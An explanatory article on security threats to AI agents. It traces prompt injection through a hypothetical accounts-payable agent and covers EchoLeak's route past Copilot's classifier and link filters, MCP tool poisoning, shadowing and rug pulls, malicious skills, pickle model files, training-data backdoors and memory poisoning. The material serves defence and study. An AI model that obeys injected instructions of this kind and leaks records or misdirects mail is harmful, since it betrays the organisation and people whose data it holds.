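# Security threats to AI agents and applications, and the dashboards that track them

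## What are AI agents, AI estates and security posture?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or running code. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process paperwork, so they give them access to internal records and accounts. This access makes agents worth attacking, because someone who can influence what an agent does can in effect use everything it has access to.

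AI agent security is the effort to prevent this, or at least to notice it and limit the damage. It takes most of its vocabulary and some of its products from older computer security. For example, Microsoft and other vendors now sell dashboards that list an organisation's AI systems and flag the risky ones.

### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical but ordinary example, a company's suppliers send invoices and questions to a shared mailbox, and the finance department sets up an accounts-payable agent to deal with them. The agent can read supplier emails, look up purchase orders, contracts and supplier bank details in a document store, and send email. It cannot move money, because a clerk releases every payment.

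The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The finance department writes the agent's instructions, which tell it to answer questions about invoices and pass disputes to a clerk. Each time the model runs, it receives these instructions along with any other text relevant to the task, such as the email it is handling. All of this text is called the context. The agent has three tools, which read the mailbox, search the document store and send email. Its memory is text that it saves in one session and retrieves in a later one, such as a note that a certain supplier always quotes the wrong order number. Its credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let the tools access these systems. For example, the agent can search the document store because it logs in with an account that has permission to read the documents.

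Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides the system differently, into six components: the foundation model, a planning module that turns a goal into a sequence of actions, memory, the tool layer, an interface to other agents, and the infrastructure everything runs on. Memory includes the current conversation, stores that last for one session, stores that last indefinitely, and learned habits of tool use. Chu doesn't list credentials separately, but they deserve their own entry because they limit what a misled agent can do. If the accounts-payable agent's account cannot open the payroll folder, the agent cannot leak payroll data through that account, no matter what anyone writes to it.

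### One cycle of work

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program around it carries out any actions. Suppose a supplier writes to ask when the company will pay invoice 4471.

1. The program fetches the email and builds the context from the instructions, descriptions of the three tools, any saved notes on this supplier and the text of the email.
2. The model processes the context and produces a short, structured piece of text that names the document-search tool and gives "4471" as the search term.
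3. The program recognises this as a tool call, checks that the agent has such a tool, and runs the search under the agent's credentials. The search returns a record: the invoice matches its purchase order, and payment is due on the 30th.
4. The program adds the record to the context and runs the model again. This time the output is a call to the email tool, with the supplier's address and a two-line reply.
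5. The program sends the email and adds a confirmation to the context. On the next run the model produces a closing note and no tool call, so the program stops.

An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times on a long task. The model's output at step 2 determined that a search would follow the email. Nobody had specified this in advance, and a differently worded email might have led to another action. By step 4, the context holds text from the finance department, the supplier and the document store, and the model receives all of it as one continuous sequence. Chu points out that tool results usually go back into the context without any explicit mark of how far to trust them.

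When instructions conflict, an agent is supposed to follow an order of precedence, which Chu writes as developer ≻ operator ≻ user ≻ environment, with the party on the left of each ≻ prevailing. In the example, the developer is the firm that built the agent software, the operator is the finance department that configured it, and the user is a clerk who gives it a task. The environment is everything the agent reads while it works, including supplier emails. The agent should therefore treat a supplier's email as information about an invoice and never as an instruction. Nothing in the five steps above enforces this, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

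A plain chatbot has no such loop. It takes in text and returns text for a person to read. If the answer is wrong, or an attacker has distorted it, most of the harm still depends on what the person does next. In the accounts-payable example, no person checks the agent's work between step 4 and the sent email. Chu writes that filtering inputs and outputs "covers" a model that keeps no state. That overstates what filters can do, but agents do differ in structure because a tool call changes something outside the conversation, sometimes irreversibly. Many services that people still call chatbots can search the web, open files and send messages, and they are agents when they do so over several steps.

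### Attack surface, vulnerability, threat and incident

These four terms come from general computer security, and people often use them loosely. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* as all the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For the accounts-payable agent, these points include the mailbox, which anyone can write to, and the document store, where anyone who can save a file can put text in front of the model. They also include the agent's memory, its credentials, the outgoing email through which data could leave, and the outside software the agent depends on.

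A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. Suppose the email tool accepts any recipient address, and the agent's account can read every supplier's bank details. Neither setting is a bug in the usual sense, and somebody probably chose both to avoid maintaining a list. But the agent's job includes both reading bank details and sending email, so the two permissions together allow the details to be emailed to anyone. Chu regards it as typical of agents that harm comes from a combination of authorised actions, each of which looks harmless alone.

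A threat is a person or event that could cause harm through such a weakness. Here it might be a fraudster who wants the bank details to forge convincing invoices. Chu describes adversaries by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The fraudster works from outside, knows only what the agent writes back, wants confidential data, and may try once or keep trying for months. A resentful employee with access to the document store is a different threat to the same agent, and so is a criminal who has tampered with a software package the agent uses. Closing the mailbox to strangers would hinder the fraudster but not the other two.

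The fraudster's action is an attack. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system's services, resources or information, or to compromise the system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. The fraudster's action meets the second part of this definition. The first part fits agents awkwardly, because the fraudster never logs in to anything and the agent reads with access that the company granted.

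An incident is an event that harms the organisation's information or systems, or puts them in immediate danger. If the agent emails forty suppliers' bank details to the fraudster, the company has an incident. It also has one if the agent sends one supplier's contract to another, even if no attacker is involved. If the fraudster writes but the agent passes the suspicious message to a clerk, the company has seen a threat, an attack and perhaps a vulnerability, but not an incident, because it has lost nothing.

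### How widely organisations use agents

By late 2026, AI agents are common in large companies and much less common elsewhere. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, published in August 2026, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion say they are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Much of this activity is in software development. About two in ten organisations, and 31% of the larger ones, are scaling coding agents.

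KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, reported a higher figure of 62% in its US survey of executives for the third quarter of 2026, up from 53% the quarter before. But that figure includes organisations that are "building, testing, or deploying" agents, so an organisation with a single pilot project would count. McKinsey and KPMG both sell advice on adopting AI, which is a reason for some caution about either number.

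Official statistics cover businesses of all kinds and give much lower figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used any AI from December 2025 to May 2026, so KPMG's 62% cannot apply to US businesses as a whole. The UK's statistics office, ONS, found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. The ONS categories do not separate agents from other AI.

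An earlier British survey counted agentic AI separately. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025. Its *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those, or roughly one business in ninety overall, used agentic AI. Use has grown since then.

Agents can still account for much of the AI activity in firms that have them. According to TechRadar's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'*, OpenAI found that agents produced 55% of the output tokens (the fragments of words that a model generates) among its business customers in the EU. OpenAI sells agents, and a few heavy users could account for much of the 55% because it measures the volume of text.

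### The AI estate and the person who answers for it

Surveys disagree partly because organisations do not know what AI they have. In the ONS data, 55% of employees say they use AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses. The two questions differ, and the inclusion of education explains part of the gap, but ONS also suggests that employees may be using AI tools independently. Larger businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology and acknowledges that this approach cannot reveal shadow AI, which is AI used inside an organisation without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for it.

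An organisation's AI estate is all of it: the AI models, applications, agents, tool servers and related accounts that the organisation runs or uses. An AI application is software that uses an AI model for part of its work, whether or not the model can act by itself. A scanner that reads the totals off PDF invoices is an AI application and no agent. At the imaginary company the estate might contain

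- the accounts-payable agent, and the account under which it logs in;
- the invoice scanner;
- an MCP server in front of the document store, that is, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard;
- coding agents on the developers' laptops;
- a meeting summariser that arrived with an update to the video-call software;
- a chatbot subscription that somebody in sales pays for personally.

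It is quite possible that only the first two ever went through a security review.

The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of securing an organisation's information and systems, is normally responsible for protecting all this. The CISO sets security policy, decides which weaknesses to tackle first on a limited budget, oversees the response to incidents, and tells the board how exposed the organisation is. But other departments own most of the systems the CISO has to protect. For example, the finance department runs the accounts-payable agent and sees no need to change it. To get the agent's permissions reduced, the CISO has to know that it exists and then show the finance department what an attacker could do with it.

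### Posture and threat detection

NIST defines *security posture* as the security status of an enterprise's networks, information and systems, given the resources (including people and policies) and capabilities it has to manage its defence and react as the situation changes. Security products generally use the term more narrowly, to mean how well a system's settings and permissions protect it at a given time. A company could therefore get an excellent posture score from such a product even if nobody is on duty at night to respond to alarms.

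A posture finding describes how an agent is set up, whether or not an attack is under way. For example, a tool can read the configuration of an accounts-payable agent and find that it can email any address and read all bank details. A detection comes from watching events as they happen, such as the same agent sending forty supplier records to an address it has never written to before. A detection calls for a response within minutes, whereas a posture finding may sit on a list for weeks. Good posture means fewer attacks succeed, but detection is still needed because an agent with sensible permissions can misuse them.

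Posture management became a product category with cloud computing. When companies began renting storage and servers from providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, any developer with an account could create a database in minutes, and could leave it open to the internet with one wrong setting. The provider secured the data centre, but customers were responsible for their own settings. In the late 2010s, vendors began to sell cloud security posture management tools, which connect to the provider's interfaces, list everything the customer has created, and check each setting against a set of rules. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) applies the same method to models, agents and their permissions.

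The method only partly carries over to AI agents. A storage folder's settings show whether it is open to the public, but the accounts-payable agent's actions tomorrow depend on both its settings and the emails that arrive overnight.

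## How can text that an agent reads take control of it?

An accounts-payable agent may act on text in a supplier's email that resembles an instruction. Developers can make this less likely, but nobody has found a way to rule it out, because of how language models process text.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model runs, software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The model then does arithmetic on these numbers to predict the next token. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the finance department or a fraudster.

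To show the model who wrote each piece of text, the program around it inserts role tags, special tokens that mark where a user's message or a tool's result begins. Training teaches the model to give less authority to text in a tool result. But the tags are part of the same token sequence as the text they label, and the model learns how to respond to them from examples. No separate mechanism enforces them.

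In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags affect the way a model represents text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a classifier to tell, from the numbers inside the model, which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags. They then put users' messages from real conversations inside tool-result tags. Across four models, the classifier still put the probability that these messages were user text at 76% to 88%, which indicates that the tags did not determine how the models represented them.

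This seems to affect whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the malicious command fixed and varied the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifier rated the command least user-like to 70% where it rated the command most user-like. A framing that sounds more like the user might also work for other reasons, but the relationship held among framings that claimed the same role. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the roles more.

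Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can remove the problem entirely. Suppose an observer looks at one of a model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

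where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of representation differ, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.9, even the best possible observer is wrong 5% of the time. Instructions and emails share much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings overlap and TV is below 1. Training also covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can phrase or encode the same request in unlimited ways.

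The proof relies on an unproven assumption. The raw embeddings certainly overlap, but in deeper layers, where the model has combined each token with its surroundings, including the role tags, Pant and colleagues only assume an overlap. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible for the models they probed. Even if it holds everywhere, the theorem only rules out a guarantee, so it is consistent with a model that fails once in a billion attempts.

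### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

An older attack called SQL injection exploits a similar confusion, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after it. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a website lets visitors look up a supplier, and its program builds each command by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, for example so that it returns every supplier's record.

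Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a blank where the name should go, and supplies the name separately. The database runs only the command and treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look for.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks misleads security staff into expecting a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because databases handle commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no separate place for data such as an email. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be preventable in the way SQL injection is.

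The agent's work also makes these attacks harder to prevent. A database can store a supplier's name without interpreting it, but an accounts-payable agent has to use what an email says to decide what to do next. "Please send the reply to our new address" is both a fact about the supplier and a request for action, and whether the agent should comply depends on who is asking and why.

Developers can put markers around the email, label it as untrusted, or warn the model not to follow instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such measures as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model itself. Each token has one embedding for instructions and another for data, which is the first rotated by 90 degrees. In tests, this reduced successful attacks without making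 the models less useful. But the tests covered single exchanges, not the many steps of an agent's work. The model also still processes data and instructions in the same calculations.

Pant and colleagues list designs their theorem doesn't cover. One that is available today uses a program outside the model to decide which tool calls to allow. Such a program could block email to any address outside the supplier list, no matter what the fraudster writes.

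### Direct and indirect injection

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, divide what a model receives into the application's instructions, the user's message, and data such as documents, web pages and tool results. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and puts hostile text in their message. In an indirect one, the hostile text arrives in the data, and the user may not know about it. A fraudster would need a clerk's login to attack the accounts-payable agent directly, but only the mailbox's address to attack it indirectly.

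Until early 2023, researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read. They found that Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser, followed instructions on the page that a human reader could not see. They also described attackers sending hostile text by email, planting it in code repositories, and tricking users into pasting it into a chatbot. They were particularly worried about email assistants, because one that both reads and sends mail could spread the hostile text to other people's assistants. The models they tested are obsolete, but later work still uses their distinction between direct and indirect attacks. Researchers have since extended the indirect category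 to text planted in an agent's memory or in the descriptions of its tools.

The instructions can also arrive in an image or a recording. Many models accept images, and Greshake and colleagues built an example with the hostile prompt inside one. A scanned invoice attached to an email could carry instructions in small, pale print that a clerk would overlook, and a filter that checks only the body of the email would miss them. In principle, an attacker could also speak the instructions in a voicemail that an agent transcribes. Damianakis and Psounis classify both kinds of attack by their words and treat the image or recording as a means of delivery. However, their collection of 444,498 attack instructions contains only text, so it can't be used to judge how well either method works. They exclude images and recordings that an attacker has subtly distorted to change a model's output, because these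 contain no readable instruction.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis define jailbreaking by its target, the model's safety training, and prompt injection by its method, overriding the instructions of an application or a user. An attacker who makes a translation tool write computer code has used prompt injection without jailbreaking the model, since code isn't forbidden content. Getting a napalm recipe from a model with no application around it is only jailbreaking.

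An attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak, and in *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace the two to a common failure that they call "instruction boundary collapse". The distinction still matters in practice. Willison complains that developers who equate the two ignore injection, because they regard an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem. The finance department would make this mistake if it relied on the vendor's assurance that the model refuses dangerous requests. A request to email somebody's bank details would probably not count as dangerous, because finance departments send bank details every day.

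### From a supplier's email to a leak

The fraudster who is after suppliers' bank details could attack the accounts-payable agent as follows.

1. The fraudster writes to the shared mailbox with what looks like a query about an unpaid invoice. Part of the message reads as though the finance department wanted the agent to collect suppliers' bank details and send them to an outside auditor. *Permission:* anyone may write to the mailbox, and the agent may read new mail before a person does.
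2. The program fetches the email and adds it to the context, next to the department's real instructions. *Permission:* the agent may process a stranger's words while it has the use of all its tools.
3. The model produces a tool call that searches the document store for bank details, and the program runs it. *Permission:* the agent's account may read every supplier's bank details, although answering one supplier never requires another's.
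4. With the records in its context, the model produces a call to the email tool, with the supposed auditor's address and the records in the body. *Permission:* the email tool accepts any recipient.
5. The program sends the email. *Permission:* the agent may send mail without a clerk's approval.

The agent had permission for every call it made, so a log that recorded only whether each call was allowed would show nothing wrong.

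The attack might well fail, because a model's output varies from one run to the next and a well-trained model may pass the email to a clerk. But the fraudster can try again with almost no effort, and can vary the text in many ways. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token texts at around 10²⁵⁰. Most are gibberish, but far too many make sense for a filter to list the hostile ones in advance.

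### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that translates code) runs on a shared computer and has permission to write to a system folder, which also holds the billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing records.

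The compiler can prevent this by checking whether the user who named the file has permission to write to it. An equivalent check is difficult for an agent, because the model that produces the tool call has processed everyone's text together. The surrounding program can verify that the model produced the call, but not whose text led to it. David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to focus on limiting the damage.

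David C recommends that an agent processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When the accounts-payable agent opened an email from a supplier, the program would restrict it to that supplier's invoices and to replies to that supplier. If the email came from an unknown address, the agent couldn't access any records.

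The rule depends on knowing who wrote the text. A fraudster who broke into a real supplier's mailbox could still obtain that supplier's records, though not everyone else's. The rule is also awkward for agents that combine text from many authors, because a strict reading would limit an agent that summarises web pages to the privileges of the least trustworthy page.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and checking for it does not require tracing who wrote what. The accounts-payable agent has all three, and removing any one prevents the leak described above.

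If the agent has no access to private data, the search at step 3 returns nothing worth stealing. The finance department could easily withdraw access to bank details, which the agent rarely needs. But the agent would be useless without access to purchase orders and contracts, so some private data would remain exposed.

If the department removed untrusted content, the agent would answer only questions typed by clerks, and the fraudster's email would never enter the context at step 2. Clerks would then have to read the mail themselves, which is the job the department wanted the agent to do. The department would also have to deal with the document store, which contains files written by suppliers.

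The easiest change is probably to restrict the agent's outward communication. If the agent could only save drafts for a clerk to check and send, the bank details would stay inside the company unless the clerk missed them. But the agent may have ways to send data out other than email. Willison also counts any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link to click, because the web address can contain stolen data. The attacker's server records each address requested from it, even if the page doesn't exist.

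The trifecta covers only data theft, but injected instructions can do other damage. If the accounts-payable agent could edit supplier records, a hostile email might get it to replace a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's. A clerk would then release the next payment to the wrong account, even though no data had left the company.

### EchoLeak

In early 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, combined all three elements. It answers an employee's questions by retrieving emails, files and chats the employee is allowed to open, and some of those emails come from strangers. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending a single email. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft and named it EchoLeak. Its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

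Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how Aim got past Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier was supposed to catch emails containing prompt injections, but it let Aim's email through because the email never mentioned AI and read like instructions to the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The email's instructions led the model to include an image in its answer, with sensitive data from the context in the image's web address. Copilot's filter for removing links to outside sites missed links written in one particular format.

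The employee's browser then automatically tried to load the image. A security rule limited it to approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the data reached the attacker's server through that service. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it, so the employee had no obvious way to find out what had happened.

The attack needed no click because the browser sent the request automatically, but the employee did have to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Copilot scanned emails in the background, but Ravia describes an email that took effect only when a question caused Copilot to retrieve it. Aim made retrieval more likely by writing one long email that covered many workplace topics. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) also assumes a victim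 who at least occasionally asks Copilot for something during normal work.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both rated the attack as requiring no account and no action by the user. Their scores differ because Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to tamper with information.

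EchoLeak has no known victims. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025, and Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because Microsoft ran the service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit in their title, which is true in the sense that it worked against a widely used product.

The repair took about five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May, and finished the work that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the repair was unusually slow, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the vulnerability to them. Ravia adds that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented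 the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks and had an interest in making EchoLeak sound alarming, but Microsoft also gave the vulnerability a high severity score.

Willison (2025), commenting on the day of the disclosure, described the attack as an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products, so it was less novel than the publicity suggested. He notes elsewhere that vendors usually respond to these attacks by closing the route through which the data left. This stops that particular theft, but the model can still follow a stranger's instructions, and somebody may find another way to get data out.

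A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to steal data through the same product. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that they had chained three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search to reach emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft also rated this flaw critical, and its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies it as command injection. The attack, called SearchLeak, required the user to click one link, but the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it.

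## Which other parts of an agent can be attacked?

EchoLeak began with an email, but the model's context also contains descriptions of the agent's tools and notes from earlier sessions. An attacker who can write to either can inject instructions there. An attacker might also bypass the model by tampering with software the agent depends on, or by exploiting an account that has more access than the agent needs.

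### Tools and MCP servers

A model learns what a tool does from a few lines of ordinary text that describe it. If the tool comes from an MCP server, the server's operators write this description. Users typically see only the tool's name or a short summary, so they would not notice hostile instructions in the full text.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning. Invariant, a company that develops security software for agents, built an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description instructed the model to first read two files on the user's computer and copy their contents into an extra field of the tool call. One file held credentials for other MCP servers, and the other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. When Invariant connected the server to Cursor, a coding agent, and used the tool, Cursor read both files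 and sent them to the server. It had asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window left out part of the input, including the key.

In a second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to both the hostile server and a trusted server with an email tool. Invariant wrote in the adding tool's description that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent every email there, even when the user had named another recipient. This attack, which Invariant calls shadowing, works because the program puts every tool's description into the same context, so one description can change how the agent uses a different tool. If a finance department connected its accounts-payable agent to a hostile currency converter, replies to suppliers could go to the wrong address even if the agent never used the converter.

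Even if the department reads every description in full before approving a server, the server's owner can change a description afterwards, which Invariant calls a rug pull. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces this weakness to MCP itself, which has no mechanism for tying an approval to one version of a description. Invariant recommends that the agent's software store a hash of the description (a short fingerprint computed from the text) at approval and check it before the tool runs. Harmless updates change the hash too, so somebody has to review them. The hash also does not reveal changes to the tool's code.

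In June 2026 Microsoft's incident response team described a rug pull against an agent much like the accounts-payable agent.

1. A finance team connects its agent to another company's MCP server, which checks suppliers' bank details against a reference database. The person responsible for the service approves the server without a separate security review.
2. A developer changes the tool's description but not its name or summary. The new text asks for a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices with every check, supposedly to help detect fraud.
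3. An analyst asks the agent a routine question about one supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary along with the bank details.
4. The server returns a plausible answer and forwards the invoices to the attacker.

Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against companies' agents in 2026, but it names no victim, and the example may be a composite. As in the theft of suppliers' bank details, the agent had permission for every action. The traces were a changed description, a tool call that contained more than usual, and a search for thirty invoices after a question about one supplier. The company would need to log the full contents of tool calls to find them. In Invariant's email experiment, too, the wrong recipient appeared only in the values the model filled in for the call.

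An agent can also leak data through tools that nobody has tampered with. GitHub, which hosts public and private code repositories, offers an official MCP server that lets agents work on a user's code. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account. Researchers posted hostile text as an issue, or bug report, in the account's public repository, where anyone may post. They then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile one, fetched information from the account's private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The published information included the account holder's salary and plans to move to South America.

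The server's code worked as intended, so GitHub could not have fixed this by patching it. The leak was possible because the agent's credentials gave it access to every repository when the task needed only one. Invariant suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have prevented the leak but also rules out tasks that span several. By default, the agent's software asks users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant notes that many people turn this off. The public pull request made the leak unusually easy to trace, but it had already exposed the salary.

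These are single demonstrations by a company that sells protection. MCPTox, a benchmark summarised in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), tested tool poisoning more widely, with 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. The 20 agent set-ups tested generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. A plausible reason is that they follow instructions more reliably, and a tool's description is a normal place for instructions. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) also lists an attack that spreads its instructions over several descriptions, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

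Some tools run code or operating-system commands, so an attacker may be able to exploit them without misleading the model. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers that face the open internet. It found that 91.8% ran without OAuth, a standard way of establishing what a caller may do, and that 687 tools offered command execution with no access controls. An attacker who found one of these tools could send it commands directly. However, 41.6% of the servers disappeared between measurements about three days apart, so many were probably experiments, and the figures may not apply to servers that companies run for their own agents. Commands sent this way leave the usual traces of an intrusion, such as unfamiliar processes and outgoing connections, which someone monitoring the machine could notice.

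### Packages, skills and model files

An agent's supply chain is everything it takes from outside, including MCP servers, code packages, plugins, model files and skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads for a particular type of task. People share skills through public registries such as ClawHub.

An attacker might publish a skill that does something useful, such as converting invoices to spreadsheets, but also contains hostile content. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), that content can be in the skill's metadata, instructions or scripts. The metadata, such as the skill's name and summary, can make an agent more likely to choose the skill. The instructions can carry a prompt injection, and the scripts can be ordinary malware. Either can use the agent's access to collect credentials or download more code. Attackers have long planted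 malicious packages in much the same way, but a scanner that looks for hostile code may overlook hostile instructions in plain English.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) analyses 157 malicious skills found in the wild. It counts 159 instances of running a script from a remote server, 119 of altering the agent's decisions (for example, to suppress security warnings) and 112 of harvesting credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that these skills were found among 98,380 registry entries, so about one in 630 was malicious. That rate does not show how many people installed them. It could also rise quickly, because the same paper cites an experiment that generated malicious tools for as little as 1.3 US cents each.

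Skills can also be dangerous by accident. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub and confirmed 315 in which input from the agent could end up running as a command or as code. Risky installation steps appeared mostly in the skills' documentation, where scans of installers miss them. Known flaws in the packages that skills depend on mattered less than their number would suggest, because an agent could rarely trigger them. Most of the hostile commands that the researchers injected ran in the agent's own command line, not in the skill's code. Restricting what an agent may run there might therefore do more good than updating every package, and each blocked command would leave a log entry.

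Model files can contain malicious code. A model's weights are only numbers, but many Python programs save them in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with its data. These instructions can call functions on the computer that opens the file. An attacker can add such a call to a working model and upload the result under a familiar-looking name. When somebody loads the file, the attacker's code runs before the model has produced any text. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, a summary of a 2026 report by the network company Cisco, describes the same risk.

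Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this problem by storing only numbers and labels, but they do not help if somebody has trained the model to misbehave. Cisco's report cites research in which 250 hostile documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, so that a certain phrase triggered hidden behaviour while the model otherwise performed as usual. A backdoor in the weights may leave no trace until somebody uses the phrase, whereas code in a pickle file leaves traces such as a network connection that opens while the model is loading.

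### Memory

A prompt injection in an email normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. Memory poisoning lasts longer, because the agent stores false or hostile content and retrieves it in later sessions. Suppose the fraudster's email mentions that a supplier now receives payment summaries at a new address, and the agent saves this as a note about the supplier. Three weeks later, a clerk asks the agent to send that supplier a payment summary. The agent retrieves the note and uses the fraudster's address. By then somebody may have deleted the email, and nothing in the clerk's request is suspicious.

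Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways for such content to get into memory:

- The hostile text contains an explicit instruction to remember something, and the agent obeys it.
- The agent has standing instructions to save anything relevant, and the model decides that the hostile text qualifies.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the model writes a summary that includes the hostile text. Attackers can encourage this by repeating a statement, which makes it seem important, and by making the text long enough to fill the context.
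- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a reusable procedure, including one that the attacker introduced.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 cases and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case the agent performed an ordinary task involving a document, email or other material that contained hostile content. A language model then judged whether the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, had reached the agent's memory. Finally, a related question in a new session tested whether the stored entry changed the agent's behaviour.

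The content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. When it did, it affected the later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results suggests that about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES worked from start to finish.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap between HERMES and OpenClaw to the agents' design. HERMES saves information more freely. False statements that looked like ordinary facts reached memory in 65% of cases on HERMES but 8% on OpenClaw. HERMES also loads its memory into the context at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Saving and recalling more helps an agent with long tasks, so developers cannot simply turn these behaviors off. The exact rates may not carry over to other agents, because the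 researchers used a single model and, for emails and web pages, pasted in the hostile text with a label marking it as untrusted instead of letting the agent fetch it.

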